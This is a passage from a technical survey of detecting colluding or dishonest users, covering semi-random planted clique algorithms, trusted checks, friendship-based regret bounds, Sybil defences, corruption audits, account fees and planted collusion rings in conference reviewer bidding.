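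The same method can find a hidden clique. Each trader's record serves as a report with n entries, 1 for a good deal and 0 for a bad one. Averaged over the honest traders' reports, the entry for an honest trader is 1 and the entry for an outsider is about 1/2, so a good estimate of this average shows who is honest. *Does robustness imply tractability?* (Steinhardt, 2017) uses this method to obtain a list of at most 4n/k groups, one of which differs from the honest group by on the order of (n/k)² log n traders. This difference is small compared with k when k is well above n^(2/3)(log n)^(1/3). A final check then removes the errors, because every honest trader has good deals with nearly everyone in the right candidate group, while outsiders have good deals with only about half of it.

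A platform with a list of ten groups needs outside information, such as a few trusted reports, to decide which one to trust. An honest trader has an easier problem because they already know that they themselves are honest. Steinhardt therefore counts recovery as successful if an algorithm can find the rest of the group when given one randomly chosen member.

### Why groups smaller than √n are unrecoverable

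Knowing one honest member lets an algorithm rule out decoys that share no members with the honest group. Steinhardt proved that outsiders can still hide any honest group much smaller than √n by building decoys that overlap it, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time.

The construction places the users at random on a square grid. For a million users and groups of 100, the grid could have 10,007 positions on each side. The construction then picks ten slopes and makes a clique of the users on each line with one of those slopes. Lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. Each user is on ten lines, one per slope, and so belongs to ten cliques of about 100 users. Because 10,007 is prime, any two lines share at most one position, so any two cliques share at most one member. Pairs of users who have no clique in common are joined by an edge with probability slightly below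 one half.

Someone who knows one honest user in this graph still has ten equally good candidates for the rest of the group. The graph fits the semi-random model only if the edges between the honest group and outsiders are independent coin tosses, but the decoys force a few of these edges to exist. On average, an outsider has only about 0.09 forced edges to the honest group, compared with about 50 that arise by chance, and a slightly lower probability for the other edges offsets this excess. Steinhardt showed that the resulting graph is almost indistinguishable from a genuine semi-random one when the groups are much smaller than √n.

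He measured success by the number of users that the true group and the algorithm's answer have in common, divided by the number who are in at least one of them. For a group of k users, the expected value of this ratio is at most of order

$$\frac{k+\log n}{\sqrt n}$$

so it shrinks towards zero when k grows more slowly than √n.

Recovery becomes possible again once k is well above √(n log n). At that size, the honest group almost certainly shares fewer than 3 log₂ n members (about 40 when n is 10,000) with any other clique of its size. If a decoy clique of 1,000 included 40 honest traders, its other 960 members would all need good deals with those 40, and any given outsider has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of that.

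An exhaustive search can therefore list the cliques of size k and keep those that barely overlap any other. Few cliques remain, because large groups with few members in common soon use up all the users. With a million users and an honest group of 50,000, Steinhardt's bound implies that at least 95 per cent of honest users belong to only one of the remaining cliques, so each of these users can identify the honest group.

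### The gap between statistical and computational thresholds

In the ordinary planted clique problem, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can find a clique of a few dozen among a million users, while the known fast algorithms need a clique of several hundred. Against the semi-random adversary, even an algorithm with unlimited time needs a group of order √n, or about 1,000. The adversary removes most of the gap between unlimited and fast algorithms by raising the statistical threshold, without making the computation easier.

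Charikar and colleagues had suggested that this might be a general pattern, in which the size at which fast algorithms can find a structure in random data is also the size at which the structure can survive an adversary. Steinhardt argued that finding much smaller cliques may depend on peculiarities of the random model. For example, some people in a real social network have unusually many contacts without belonging to any close group.

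When Steinhardt wrote, the best fast algorithm could recover the honest group only if it had at least about n^(2/3) members. He asked whether a fast algorithm could recover groups as small as √(n log n), a size at which exhaustive search works, and such an algorithm took eight years to find.

This does not affect the planted clique conjecture, which concerns outsiders whose links to each other are random. A fast method for finding a small honest group among such outsiders would still be valuable. But if the outsiders coordinate as in Steinhardt's construction, honest users in a small group lack the information to find one another, however much computing power they have.

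### Algorithms from a constant fraction down to √n

Feige and Kilian's original algorithm works in polynomial time if the honest group is a fixed fraction of all users, such as a tenth. It solves a semidefinite program that assigns a vector to each user, rounds the vectors to get candidate groups, and then corrects the errors. It still works if outsiders see the coin tosses and deliberately spoil some of their good deals with honest users.

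Their algorithm works even when most deals between honest users and outsiders go well. The probability of a bad deal only has to exceed about (ln n)/k, which gives each outsider an average of at least ln n bad deals with honest users. With 5,000 honest users among 10,000, that is about nine bad deals per outsider. If bad deals are rarer, some outsiders will have none by chance. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique of size k unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. Feige and Kilian proved this result, which McKenzie, Mehta and Trevisan (2018) cite in *A New Algorithm for the Robust Semi-random Independent Set Problem*.

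After Charikar and colleagues reduced the required group size to about n^(2/3)(log n)^(1/3), McKenzie and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor and also allowed for spoiled deals. They too assign vectors to users, but the usual semidefinite program for cliques can fail in this model. The program fixes the total length of the vectors, and outsiders can arrange their links so that their own vectors take up all of it and the honest users' vectors shrink to zero.

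McKenzie and colleagues instead require every vector to have length one, and any two users whose deal went badly to have perpendicular vectors. Within these constraints, the program makes the vectors as similar as possible overall. If the honest users' vectors were far apart, replacing them all with a single new vector perpendicular to everyone else's would give a better solution. So the average squared distance between honest users' vectors is at most of order n/k^(3/2), which is small once k is well above n^(2/3).

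To find the group, the algorithm takes each user in turn and collects the users whose vectors are within 45 degrees of that user's vector. Any two of the collected vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, so they can't be perpendicular, and their users must form a clique. This gives at most n candidate groups.

*Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (Buhai, Kothari and Steurer, 2022) reduces the required size of the honest group to n^(1/2+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, with a running time of n^(O(1/ε)). The algorithm relies on a certificate (a proof that a computer can check quickly) that no other large clique contains many honest users. If the certificate limits this overlap to ℓ users, the algorithm works for honest groups larger than about √(nℓ).

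Certificates based on eigenvalues can only show that ℓ is at most about n/k. Substituting this into k ≈ √(nℓ) gives k ≈ n^(2/3), which is why the earlier methods stopped there. Buhai and colleagues used larger sum-of-squares programs to lower the bound on ℓ to n^ε. They multiplied together the records of several shared honest users at a time. A large overlap would then produce more mutually opposed vectors than can fit in n dimensions.

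They also found evidence that this kind of certification can't be done with much less computation. When k is n^(1/2+ε), low-degree polynomials need a degree of order 1/ε to detect the overlaps that a certificate must rule out. In 2024, Błasiok and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that uses no certificate, works for groups larger than about √n(log n)², and takes about n^2.872 steps.

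*Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, June 2025) gives the latest improvement. It proves that essentially the same algorithm works for any group larger than a constant multiple of √(n log n), which answers Steinhardt's question. The table omits constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

| Method | Smallest group | Example with a million users | Running time | Allows spoiled deals with honest users |
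|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feige and Kilian | A fixed fraction of n | 100,000 (if the fraction is 10%) | Polynomial | Yes |
| Charikar and colleagues | n^(2/3)(log n)^(1/3) | 24,000 | Polynomial | No |
| McKenzie and colleagues | n^(2/3) | 10,000 | Polynomial | Yes |
| Buhai and colleagues | n^(1/2+ε) | 4,000 (if ε = 0.1) | n^(O(1/ε)) | Yes |
| Błasiok and colleagues | √n(log n)² | 191,000 | n^2.872 | No |
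| Guruswami and Wang | √(n log n) | 3,700 | Polynomial | No |
| Exhaustive search | √(n log n) | 3,700 | n^(O(log n)) | Yes |

Ignoring constants, the logarithmic factors in the 2024 bound, √n(log n)², make it larger than the n^(2/3) bound proved by McKenzie and colleagues unless there are more than about 10^20 users, so it was the weaker bound for any real platform. The 2025 bound is smaller than n^(2/3) even for a few hundred users.

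Steinhardt conjectures that √(n log n) is also the statistical threshold. Proving it would require decoys that share about log n members with the honest group, instead of one. If he is right, the thresholds for fast algorithms and for algorithms with unlimited computing time differ only by a constant factor in this model.

### How the greedy algorithm works

The algorithm of Błasiok and colleagues is simple. In the earlier example of 10,000 traders, 1,000 of them honest, each trader's record is a row of 10,000 entries, with +1 for a good deal and −1 for a bad one. The match score of two rows is the number of columns where they agree minus the number where they disagree.

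Two honest traders agree on all the columns for honest traders, which adds about 1,000 to their match score. Their entries in the other 9,000 columns are independent coin tosses, which add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 95. A basic version of the algorithm picks one trader at random and collects everyone whose match score with that trader is at least 500. If the chosen trader is honest, this collects the whole honest group.

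It may also collect outsiders. An outsider's results with honest traders are random, so those columns add little to the score. But in the other 9,000 columns, the outsider can see an honest trader's entries and copy them, which gives a score of about 9,000.

Copying several honest traders at once is harder because their entries are independent. The outsider's best strategy is to copy the majority entry in each column. If it does this for b honest rows, its score with each of them is about 0.8 × 9,000/√b. This stays above 500 until b reaches about 200, so one outsider can pass as a match for about 200 of the 1,000 honest traders.

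To prove that no strategy does much better, let B be the set of b honest traders whom the outsider matches, and let v_i(j) be trader i's entry in column j. The b match scores add up to at least bk/2. They also can't exceed what the outsider would get by choosing the sign of the total in every column. Apart from the small contribution of the honest columns, which fits within the same bound, this gives

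$$\frac{bk}{2}\;\le\;\sum_j\Big|\sum_{i\in B}v_i(j)\Big|\;\le\;C\left(n\sqrt b+b\sqrt{n\log n}\right)$$

for some constant C. The first term on the right is the typical size of the sum, since b coin tosses add up to about √b in each of n columns. The second allows for the outsider's freedom to choose which honest traders to copy. If k is a large enough multiple of √(n log n), the second term is less than half of the left side. What remains is bk/4 ≤ Cn√b, so b is at most of order n²/k².

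The basic version hasn't been proven to work for small groups. If each of the 9,000 outsiders could match 200 honest traders, there would be 1.8 million matches, or an average of 1,800 for each honest trader, and the collected set would contain more outsiders than honest traders. In general, the average number of intruders is at most of order n³/k³, and this bound is smaller than k only if k exceeds n^(3/4). Guruswami and Wang note that this threshold is a limit of the proof, and that nobody has shown that outsiders can always defeat the basic version below it.

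The full algorithm picks three traders and multiplies their rows column by column. If all three are honest, the product is +1 in the honest columns. In every other column it is the product of three coin tosses, which is also a fair coin toss. The combined row therefore looks like another honest trader's row, and the algorithm can compare it with everyone's row as before.

An outsider can still match only about n²/k² of the roughly 166 million combinations of three honest traders. Combined rows are uncorrelated even if they share a trader, so the totals in each column are still about √b. The second term in the bound hardly changes, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of rows to choose from. If each outsider can match about 200 combinations, then on average 9,000 × 200/166 million, or about 0.01, outsiders match a random honest combination. In general, this number is of order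 n³/k⁵, which is smaller than k whenever k exceeds √n.

Using two traders at a time would require groups larger than about n^(3/5). Using four would not help, because Steinhardt's lower bound rules out recovering groups smaller than √n.

Three randomly chosen traders are all honest about once in 1,000 tries, so the probability that at least one of 5,000 tries picks three honest traders is more than 99 per cent. The algorithm then removes from each collected set anyone who has good deals with fewer than 999 of the others. This removes any outsiders, because an outsider has good deals with only about half of the honest traders.

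Finally, the algorithm discards every clique that shares more than about 40 members with another clique on the list. The honest group stays on the list, and at most 18 cliques remain in the example. For larger graphs, the length of the list approaches n/k.

The 2024 and 2025 results differ in how they bound the column totals. Błasiok and colleagues treated the totals as a vector and bounded its length using a general theorem about random matrices, which introduced extra logarithmic factors. Guruswami and Wang added up the absolute values directly. They adapted this argument from Mary Wootters's 2013 work on error-correcting codes, where the corresponding problem is that a garbled message may resemble too many valid ones.

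### When outsiders also choose their dealings with honest users

All these guarantees depend on some randomness in the links between honest users and outsiders. This randomness limits how many honest rows an outsider can copy and prevents decoys from including many honest users.

Some of the results still hold if outsiders can spoil deals that would have gone well. Honest traders' rows are then no longer random, so the proof for the greedy algorithm no longer works. The method of Buhai and colleagues still works for groups of size n^(1/2+ε), and exhaustive search still works down to about √(n log n). Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can match exhaustive search here. If none can, a computational gap would return solely because outsiders can refuse to cooperate. Błasiok and colleagues know of no other problem in which this happens.

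The guarantees also weaken if outsiders usually treat honest users well. If deals between the two groups go well with probability p above one half, the group size that Błasiok and colleagues require is multiplied by (p/(1−p))⁴, which is 6,561 when p = 0.9. The requirement of McKenzie and colleagues is proportional to 1/(1−p), so it is only five times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 1/2.

Honest users may also disagree with each other sometimes. Steinhardt conjectured that if honest pairs have an edge with probability p and honest–outsider pairs with probability q, the statistical threshold is, up to logarithmic factors,

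$$\sqrt{\frac{n(p+q)}{(p-q)^2}}$$

If q is one half, a group whose members agree 90 per cent of the time would need to be about 1.2 times as large as one whose members always agree. At 75 per cent agreement, it would need to be about 1.8 times as large.

If outsiders have full control over their dealings with honest users, recovery can fail for groups of any size up to half the community. Suppose there are 1,000 honest traders and 1,000 outsiders. Each outsider cheats a different honest trader and deals well with everybody else. Picking one trader from each of these 1,000 pairs always gives a group whose members have only good deals with each other. There are 2^1000 such groups, and nothing in the records distinguishes the honest one. Knowing one honest trader identifies the honest member of only one pair.

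The outsiders in this example do little damage, since each honest trader has one bad deal out of 1,999. Christiano's regret bounds cover this case because they don't assume that any links are random, but they give a weaker guarantee for small groups. With 10,000 users and one deal per pair, a regret bound of √(NT) guarantees nothing to groups smaller than about 1,190. With random links, the greedy algorithm can recover a group of about 300, ignoring constants.

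## Guarantees bought with trusted checks, social links or entry costs

When outsiders can build groups that look exactly like the honest one, no algorithm can tell from the reports alone which group to trust. A platform can get around this by adding something outsiders can't freely imitate: a few ratings of its own, a record of who knows whom, mutual audits, or a fee for opening an account.

### A manager who rates a few items

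Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who asks n workers to rate n items. An unknown fraction α of the workers are reliable. The others may collude, and they know how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to select the best fraction β of the items and can rate a few personally.

With 99 per cent probability, the manager can select items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. This takes a number of ratings of order

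$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\ \text{ per worker}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ by the manager}$$

The table leaves out constants. Its last column uses a smaller formula, log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which Steinhardt and colleagues think might be achievable but have not proved.

| Reliable workers | Items wanted | Error | Ratings by the manager | Ratings per worker, proved | Ratings per worker, hoped for |
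|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Best 50% | 0.2 | 150 | 10,000 | 35 |
| 50% | Best 50% | 0.1 | 740 | 160,000 | 140 |
| 20% | Best 10% | 0.1 | 6,200 | 12.5 million | 1,600 |

Neither proved number depends on n, so a manager with a million workers needs no more checks than one with 20,000. But the workers' number is so large that its independence from n matters only for enormous collections. In the last row, a worker would have to rate every item unless the collection held more than 12.5 million. The manager's number is close to optimal, because no method can work with fewer than about 1/(βε²) checks when α is at most β.

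If most workers are unreliable, the manager has to check some items. Otherwise the unreliable workers could collude to copy the reliable workers' behaviour with the items shuffled, for example by rating item 17 the way reliable workers rate item 3, and the manager couldn't tell which group was reliable.

### Why the work doesn't grow with the number of workers

If each worker rates 100 items out of a million, two workers will almost never have rated the same one, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in a complete table by choosing βn items for each worker that fit that worker's ratings. A cap on the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, forces many rows to resemble one another. The reliable workers broadly agree on the best items, so their rows can all be the same.

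Let k be the number of ratings per worker. The reliable workers' ratings of the best items add up to at most αβkn, and the algorithm can tolerate an error of ε times that amount. Random noise shifts the total by at most about √k times the nuclear norm, and the algorithm caps that norm at 2n√(β/α)/ε. The tolerated error and the noise bound are both proportional to n, so n cancels when they are set equal, and solving for k gives the formula for the workers.

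The manager's work does not grow with the number of workers, because at most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one. The manager rates some random items, finds the αn rows that best match those ratings, and averages those rows to get the final selection.

Colluders can influence the reliable workers' rows only by using up the cap on the nuclear norm. A second rule limits each row to at most βn selected items, which stops a simpler attack. Without this limit, if only a tenth of the items were good, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of all items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave top marks to a tenth.

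The theorem assumes that the manager assigns items at random, that reliable workers make independent errors, and that they rank items roughly as the manager would. Reliable workers don't have to be very accurate. If each rating is right 60 per cent of the time, the error bound rises from ε to 6ε, and bringing it back to ε takes about 1,300 times as many ratings per worker. Marketplace reviews don't fit the assumptions well, because buyers choose what to review and may share misconceptions.

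### A few verified reports

Charikar and colleagues introduced a general version of this idea, the semi-verified model. The learner has many reports, a fraction α of them honest, and a few more that someone has verified. If an algorithm has produced a list of m candidate answers, the learner needs about log m verified reports to choose among them.

Conversely, a method that needs a few verified reports can be run without them to produce a list of candidate answers. Suppose three verified reports are enough for some task, and a tenth of the untrusted reports are honest. Three untrusted reports chosen at random are all honest about once in 1,000 tries, so running the method on a few thousand such sets of three will almost certainly produce a list that includes a good answer.

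A single verified report is sometimes enough. Suppose the learner must choose d weights, and the loss on a report depends only on a weighted sum of its entries. The learner can use the untrusted reports to narrow the possible weights to a small ellipsoid, then use the verified report to choose a point inside it. If a fraction α of the reports is honest, the error is of order 1/√α, compared with √d for one verified report alone. With a tenth of the reports honest and 10,000 weights, these are about 3 and 100, apart from a common factor.

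This guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. For a standard linear classification problem, it allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, which is more than 1. A learner that ignored the data and set every weight to zero would have a loss of only 0.69.

With enough reviewers, a few checks can help even a tiny honest minority. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n products that are each either good or bad. Every reviewer rates r random products, and honest reviewers get each one wrong with probability p. The learner also knows the true quality of a fixed number of random products. It can then classify nearly all the others correctly if the honest fraction satisfies

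$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each reviewer gives ten ratings and honest reviewers make no mistakes, the honest fraction has to exceed one in 1,024. If honest reviewers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, it has to exceed about one in 357. At the threshold, the other reviewers can make every pattern of ratings equally common, so the data contain no information.

The method eliminates possible rating patterns for pairs of products. Each pair has four possible patterns. If honest, error-free reviewers make up more than a quarter of those who rated both products, the true pattern accounts for more than a quarter of the reviews. Some other pattern must then account for less than a quarter, so the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every pair leaves so few substantially different possibilities that the learner can decide among them with a fixed number of checks.

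The method needs about n^r reviewers for n products and r ratings each. With 1,000 products and two ratings each, it needs about a million reviewers, more than a quarter of whom must be honest. With ten ratings each, it would need about 10^30.

Faster algorithms also need more trusted checks. With two ratings per reviewer, 5 per cent errors and 99 per cent confidence, Meister and Valiant's linear-time algorithm needs about 1,500 checks, while a method that takes at least n^r steps needs about 200. With ten ratings per reviewer, the linear-time algorithm needs about 100 million checks and the slower method about 700. Meister and Valiant left open whether a nearly linear-time algorithm could work with few checks.

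The target group may share tastes rather than honesty. Suppose a company has old survey data that doesn't show which customers were students. It could hire a few students to rate a small random selection of products, then use their answers to extract students' opinions of all the other products from the survey data.

Trusted checks can also replace computation in the search for a ring. In the earlier example of 50 colluders among 10,000 users, fast tests could find the rest of the ring once four members were known, but guessing four members correctly took about 1.8 billion tries. If investigators have already confirmed four members, they don't need to guess.

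### A regret bound that uses friendships

Dishonest users can befriend one another freely, but they may find it harder to befriend honest users. Christiano's thesis uses this in a regret bound for the expert problem. Suppose each user has exactly k friends, and a fraction a of all friendships join a member of H to someone outside H. With N users, M experts and T rounds, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\left(N\left(a+\frac{\log k}{k}\right)+\log M\right)}$$

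The basic algorithm has N in place of N(a + (log k)/k). If k = 100 and a = 0.01, then (log k)/k is about 0.046, so the term falls from N to about 0.056N.

In the earlier example with 1,000 users, 900 of them honest, this reduces the regret per honest user from about 11 to 2.8. The full algorithm that learns the proportion of honest users but doesn't use friendships has a regret of 4.9 per honest user. With 100 dishonest users, a = 0.01 means that each of them has on average five honest friends and 95 dishonest ones.

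For each expert, the algorithm keeps a matrix X of the probabilities that users belong together. It chooses X to do well on past reports while keeping a stabilising term small. In simplified form, that term is

$$R(X)=-\log\det(X+I)-\frac{1}{k}\operatorname{Tr}(A_E X)$$

where A_E records who is friends with whom. The first part is the log determinant from online local learning. The second gives a bonus for placing friends in the same group, so a grouping that follows friendships takes less evidence to learn. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that no matrix can score very well on both parts at once. Such a matrix would be the algorithm's starting point, and it could be far from every real grouping.

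The 0.056N figure omits constants. Christiano's proof multiplies log k/k by 16, which raises the figure to about 0.76N. The corresponding figure without friendships is 0.69N, so the proved bound is no improvement at k = 100. With 1,000 friends each, the bound falls to about 0.12N. The factor of 16 comes from a coarse inequality, so the algorithm may do better than the bound.

Christiano knows of no statistical reason why log k/k couldn't be reduced to 1/k, but a term of order N/k has to remain. If users form separate clusters of k friends and only one member of each cluster is ever active, the friendships provide no information about how the active users relate to each other.

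The calculation also involves far more work. In the example, each of the basic algorithm's 100 million small updates becomes a semidefinite program with a matrix of four million entries.

Friendships make fake accounts less harmful. If an attacker adds accounts that are friends only with each other, the number of friendships between honest and dishonest users stays the same. Each new account then adds 0.046 to the term instead of 1, so about 22 of them have the same effect as one account in the basic bound. Their activity still increases T.

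### Fake accounts that befriend honest users

Security researchers use friendship graphs more directly, to defend against fake accounts, which they call Sybils. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues divide these defences into Sybil detection and Sybil tolerance, a distinction similar to the one between recovery and protection.

SybilLimit detects fake accounts using random walks. Two users each take many short walks through the graph and record the last friendship on each walk. If there are m friendships and each user records √m random ones, the two lists overlap with probability about 63 per cent. Few friendships lead from fake accounts to the honest part of the graph, so walks from a fake account rarely reach it, and the account's list seldom overlaps with an honest user's.

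This requires the number of friendships between honest users and fakes to grow more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of honest users. Short walks must also reach all of the honest part of the network about equally well. *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) reviewed evidence against both assumptions. People accept requests from fake accounts more often than the protocol's designers expected. Honest users also form tight communities with few friendships between them, so one honest community can look like a cluster of fakes to a member of another.

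In tests on a Facebook graph, SybilLimit worked well when the attacker's friendships with honest users equalled about 1 per cent of genuine friendships, but its accuracy fell quickly above that level. Before running the protocol, the platform must also remove users with few friends, which eliminated more than 85 per cent of users in a network derived from Wikipedia edits.

Alvisi and colleagues therefore propose the smaller goal of letting an honest user find trustworthy people within their own community. Their method takes random walks that keep returning to that user, then ranks everyone by how often the walks visit them, divided by their number of friends. For most starting users in a community with few outside links, nearly everyone at the top of the ranking belongs to the community. On the Facebook graph, the method tolerated about five times as many attack links as SybilLimit.

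The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. An earlier method grew a community by repeatedly adding whichever neighbour left the community with the smallest share of its links going outside. Alvisi and colleagues showed that an attacker with two links to one honest user could make this method accept an unlimited number of fake accounts.

A cruder attack defeats all these methods. On the Chinese social network RenRen, other researchers found fake accounts that were not friends with each other but had many honest friends. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack on the Facebook graph and measured how often each method ranked a random honest user above a random fake. The five methods, including their own, scored between 34 and 49 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent.

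Christiano's regret bound weakens under the same attack but doesn't fail. If a tenth of all accounts are isolated fakes and everyone has 100 friends, a fifth of all friendships are between honest users and fakes. Ignoring constants, the term in the bound becomes about 0.25N. This is still below N, although a version in the thesis that ignores friendships achieves 0.1N when a tenth of users are dishonest. The algorithm still works because friendships affect only its initial assumptions, which it then corrects using users' reports, while a method that relies only on the graph can't make this correction.

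Simple checks can force attackers back into a more detectable pattern. Suppose honest users accept 10 per cent of friend requests from fake accounts, and the platform flags accounts whose requests succeed less than half the time. A fake that sends 100 requests to honest users gains ten friends. To avoid being flagged, it must also send 80 successful requests to other fakes, so eight-ninths of its friends are fakes.

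### Audits between members of a network

*Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) models a network whose members, such as banks or government agencies, audit their neighbours and report to a central agency. Truthful members always report correctly whether a neighbour is corrupt, while corrupt members may report anything and coordinate their lies.

In a well-connected network, identifying truthful members can be easy. The agency keeps only the links between members who vouch for each other. A truthful member never vouches for a corrupt one, so every connected group that remains is either entirely truthful or entirely corrupt. If at most 50 of 1,000 members are corrupt, any group of more than 50 must be truthful. A computer can find the groups in time proportional to the number of links.

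The method fails if corrupt members split the truthful ones into small groups. In a chain of 1,000 offices, where each office audits its neighbors, 31 evenly spaced corrupt offices leave truthful stretches of at most 31 offices. If the agency knows only that up to 62 offices are corrupt, it can't be sure that any particular stretch is truthful. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle therefore obtained their strongest results for expanders, networks in which every set of members has many links to the rest.

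Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, extended the analysis to all networks. Let m be the smallest number of corrupt members that can prevent the agency from identifying even one truthful member. Their linear-time algorithm finds a truthful member whenever fewer than m/2 are corrupt. Under the small-set expansion hypothesis, however, it is NP-hard for a briber to find a set of members whose corruption would prevent identification and whose size is within any constant factor of m.

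In the planted clique problem, hiding a group is easy and finding it seems hard. A single agreement between two reviewers is almost no evidence that they belong to a ring, so the platform has to search for a pattern across many users. In an audit network, the briber has the hard search instead, because they must find a small set of members whose corruption breaks the network into small pieces. The agency can combine reports one link at a time, since a truthful report settles a neighbour's status. Its goal is also easier than the platform's, because it needs to identify only one truthful member.

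This protection is limited because the briber's problem is hard only in some networks, and a fast algorithm can find a plan within a factor of order log n of the cheapest. The simple grouping method also requires perfect audits. If one truthful member mistakenly vouches for a corrupt neighbour who vouches back, the method merges a truthful group with a corrupt one. Buyers' ratings are much less reliable than these audits.

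### Fees, deposits and proof of personhood

Christiano's reputation protocol assumes verifiable identities and doesn't stop an attacker from opening many accounts. A platform can make that costly by charging a fee or requiring a refundable deposit to open an account. It can also require proof of personhood, a credential that each person can obtain only once.

The regret bounds suggest how large a fee would need to be. Over 100 deals, honest users lose at most about 22 per dishonest account under Christiano's protocol, and no protocol can guarantee a loss below about 10 per dishonest account.

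In the earlier example, 90,000 fake accounts raised the bound on total regret from about 215,000 to 2.15 million. A fee of 21.5 per account would raise enough from the fakes to compensate honest users for the increase. But honest users would have to pay it too, and someone who gains 0.1 per deal earns only 10 from 100 deals. An algorithm that matched the lower bound would roughly halve the fee, to about 10, but no known fast algorithm does.

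The fee could be much lower if users only need to choose from a fixed list of policies. In that example, 9,000 fake accounts raised the regret of each of the 900 honest users from 4.9 to about 16. Summed over the honest users, that is an increase of about 1.1 per fake account.

A fee that covers the damage may not deter the attacker. A merchant who expects 50 units of profit from each paid account will still pay a fee of 21.5, while a fee of 2 would deter one who expects only 1.

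A deposit seems fairer because honest users get their money back. But the platform has to identify dishonest users to keep their deposits, which is the recovery problem that Christiano's algorithms avoid. A ring could also make false reports so that honest users lose their deposits. If the platform instead returns every deposit after a year, an attacker loses only the interest, about 1 unit on a deposit of 21.5 at 5 per cent.

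Proof of personhood puts more of the burden on attackers. Someone who wants 90,000 accounts must persuade 90,000 people to lend their credentials and pay to borrow them, an expense honest users don't have. Honest users still face inconvenience and lose some privacy, and people who can't obtain a credential are shut out. A credential also doesn't show that its owner is honest, so a merchant can still pay a few hundred real people for good reviews.

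However, keeping out fake accounts can make such a ring easier to find. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, the largest-eigenvalue test would miss a ring of 150 real people, because 150 is only about half of √n (316). If 90,000 of those accounts are fake and the credential removes them, √n falls to 100 and the test can detect the ring.

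## Experiments with colluders planted in test data

In most real data, nobody knows for certain who is colluding. Researchers therefore insert their own ring of colluders and check whether detection software finds it. This gives them a known answer to compare with, but it also means they decide how the colluders behave.

### Reviewers who bid for each other's papers

Large computer science conferences recruit many authors as reviewers and let them bid on the papers they would like to review. Authors in a ring can bid for one another's papers and then review them favourably. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted such rings in two sets of bids:

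- The AAMAS data contain real bids from a 2021 conference on AI agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, 398 of them authors. The public data don't show who wrote what, so Jecmen and colleagues picked three people with a conflict of interest as each paper's authors.
- The S2ORC data contain 2,446 papers and 2,483 reviewers, 984 of them authors. The authorship is real, but the bids are artificial and imitate the statistics of a large machine-learning conference.

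In the main experiment, an arrow runs from one reviewer to another if the first reviewer bid on at least one of the second reviewer's papers. Jecmen and colleagues picked k authors at random as colluders and added arrows among them until the group reached a set density, the share of possible arrows that are present. They repeated this 50 times for each group size and density. The detectors received only bids and authorship as input, not the number of colluders.

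Most of the detectors were general methods for finding dense groups in a graph. TellTail had previously found fake followers on Twitter, and Fraudar was designed to detect fake product reviews. The score was the overlap ratio that Steinhardt also used, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either.

When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best detector scored 31 per cent on average. A detector that flagged ten people, about five of them correctly, would get this score, though the average may also mix complete successes with complete failures. Larger rings were easier to find. In the AAMAS data, Fraudar did very well on rings of 20 or more that had made at least 80 per cent of their possible bids, but it missed rings of 14 entirely, even when they had made every possible bid.

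Jecmen and colleagues then assigned three reviewers to each paper, using a formula that gives weight to bids. Rings that escaped every detector got a member assigned to up to 30 per cent of their papers in the AAMAS data and 24 per cent in S2ORC. Up to 54 per cent of the colluders in AAMAS and 35 per cent in S2ORC had at least one paper reviewed by another member. The AAMAS figures come from a ring of 16, whose members would review only about 7 per cent of the ring's papers under random assignment.

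Honest reviewers with shared interests also form dense groups. In S2ORC, some groups of four honest authors had each bid on all of the others' papers. Counting such groups quickly became too slow as group size increased. A server with 112 processors could not get through the roughly 5 trillion groups of six in the AAMAS data, or the roughly 8 trillion groups of five in S2ORC, within 24 hours.

### Follow-ups with simulated reviewers and review scores

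In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with 140 reviewers and 100 papers, using a language model to play each reviewer. Either 18 or 47 of the 92 authors colluded, in rings of two or three people with matching expertise. Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that reached a ring partner from under 30 per cent to between 72 and 77 per cent. The table shows how many colluders each detector found and how many people it flagged in total.

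| Detector | Bids used | 18 colluders: found / flagged | 47 colluders: found / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TellTail | All positive bids | 2.0 / 15.0 | 12.3 / 16.7 |
| TellTail | Strongest bids only | 3.2 / 4.2 | 5.9 / 7.4 |
| Greedy search for the densest group | All positive bids | 16 / 89 | 42 / 77 |
| Fraudar | All positive bids | 15 / 97 | 41 / 101 |
| Fraudar | Strongest bids only | 6 / 36 | 9 / 21 |

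TellTail picked out researchers with common interests, whether or not they colluded. It flagged 16.7 people, 12.3 of them colluders, but when Zhou and colleagues ran it on a version of the conference in which everyone was honest, it still flagged 12.0 of the same 47 people. With only the strongest bids, collusion raised the number flagged among the 47 from 4.0 to 5.9. These figures come from a single simulated conference, and Zhou and colleagues caution that they do not show such rings to be undetectable in general.

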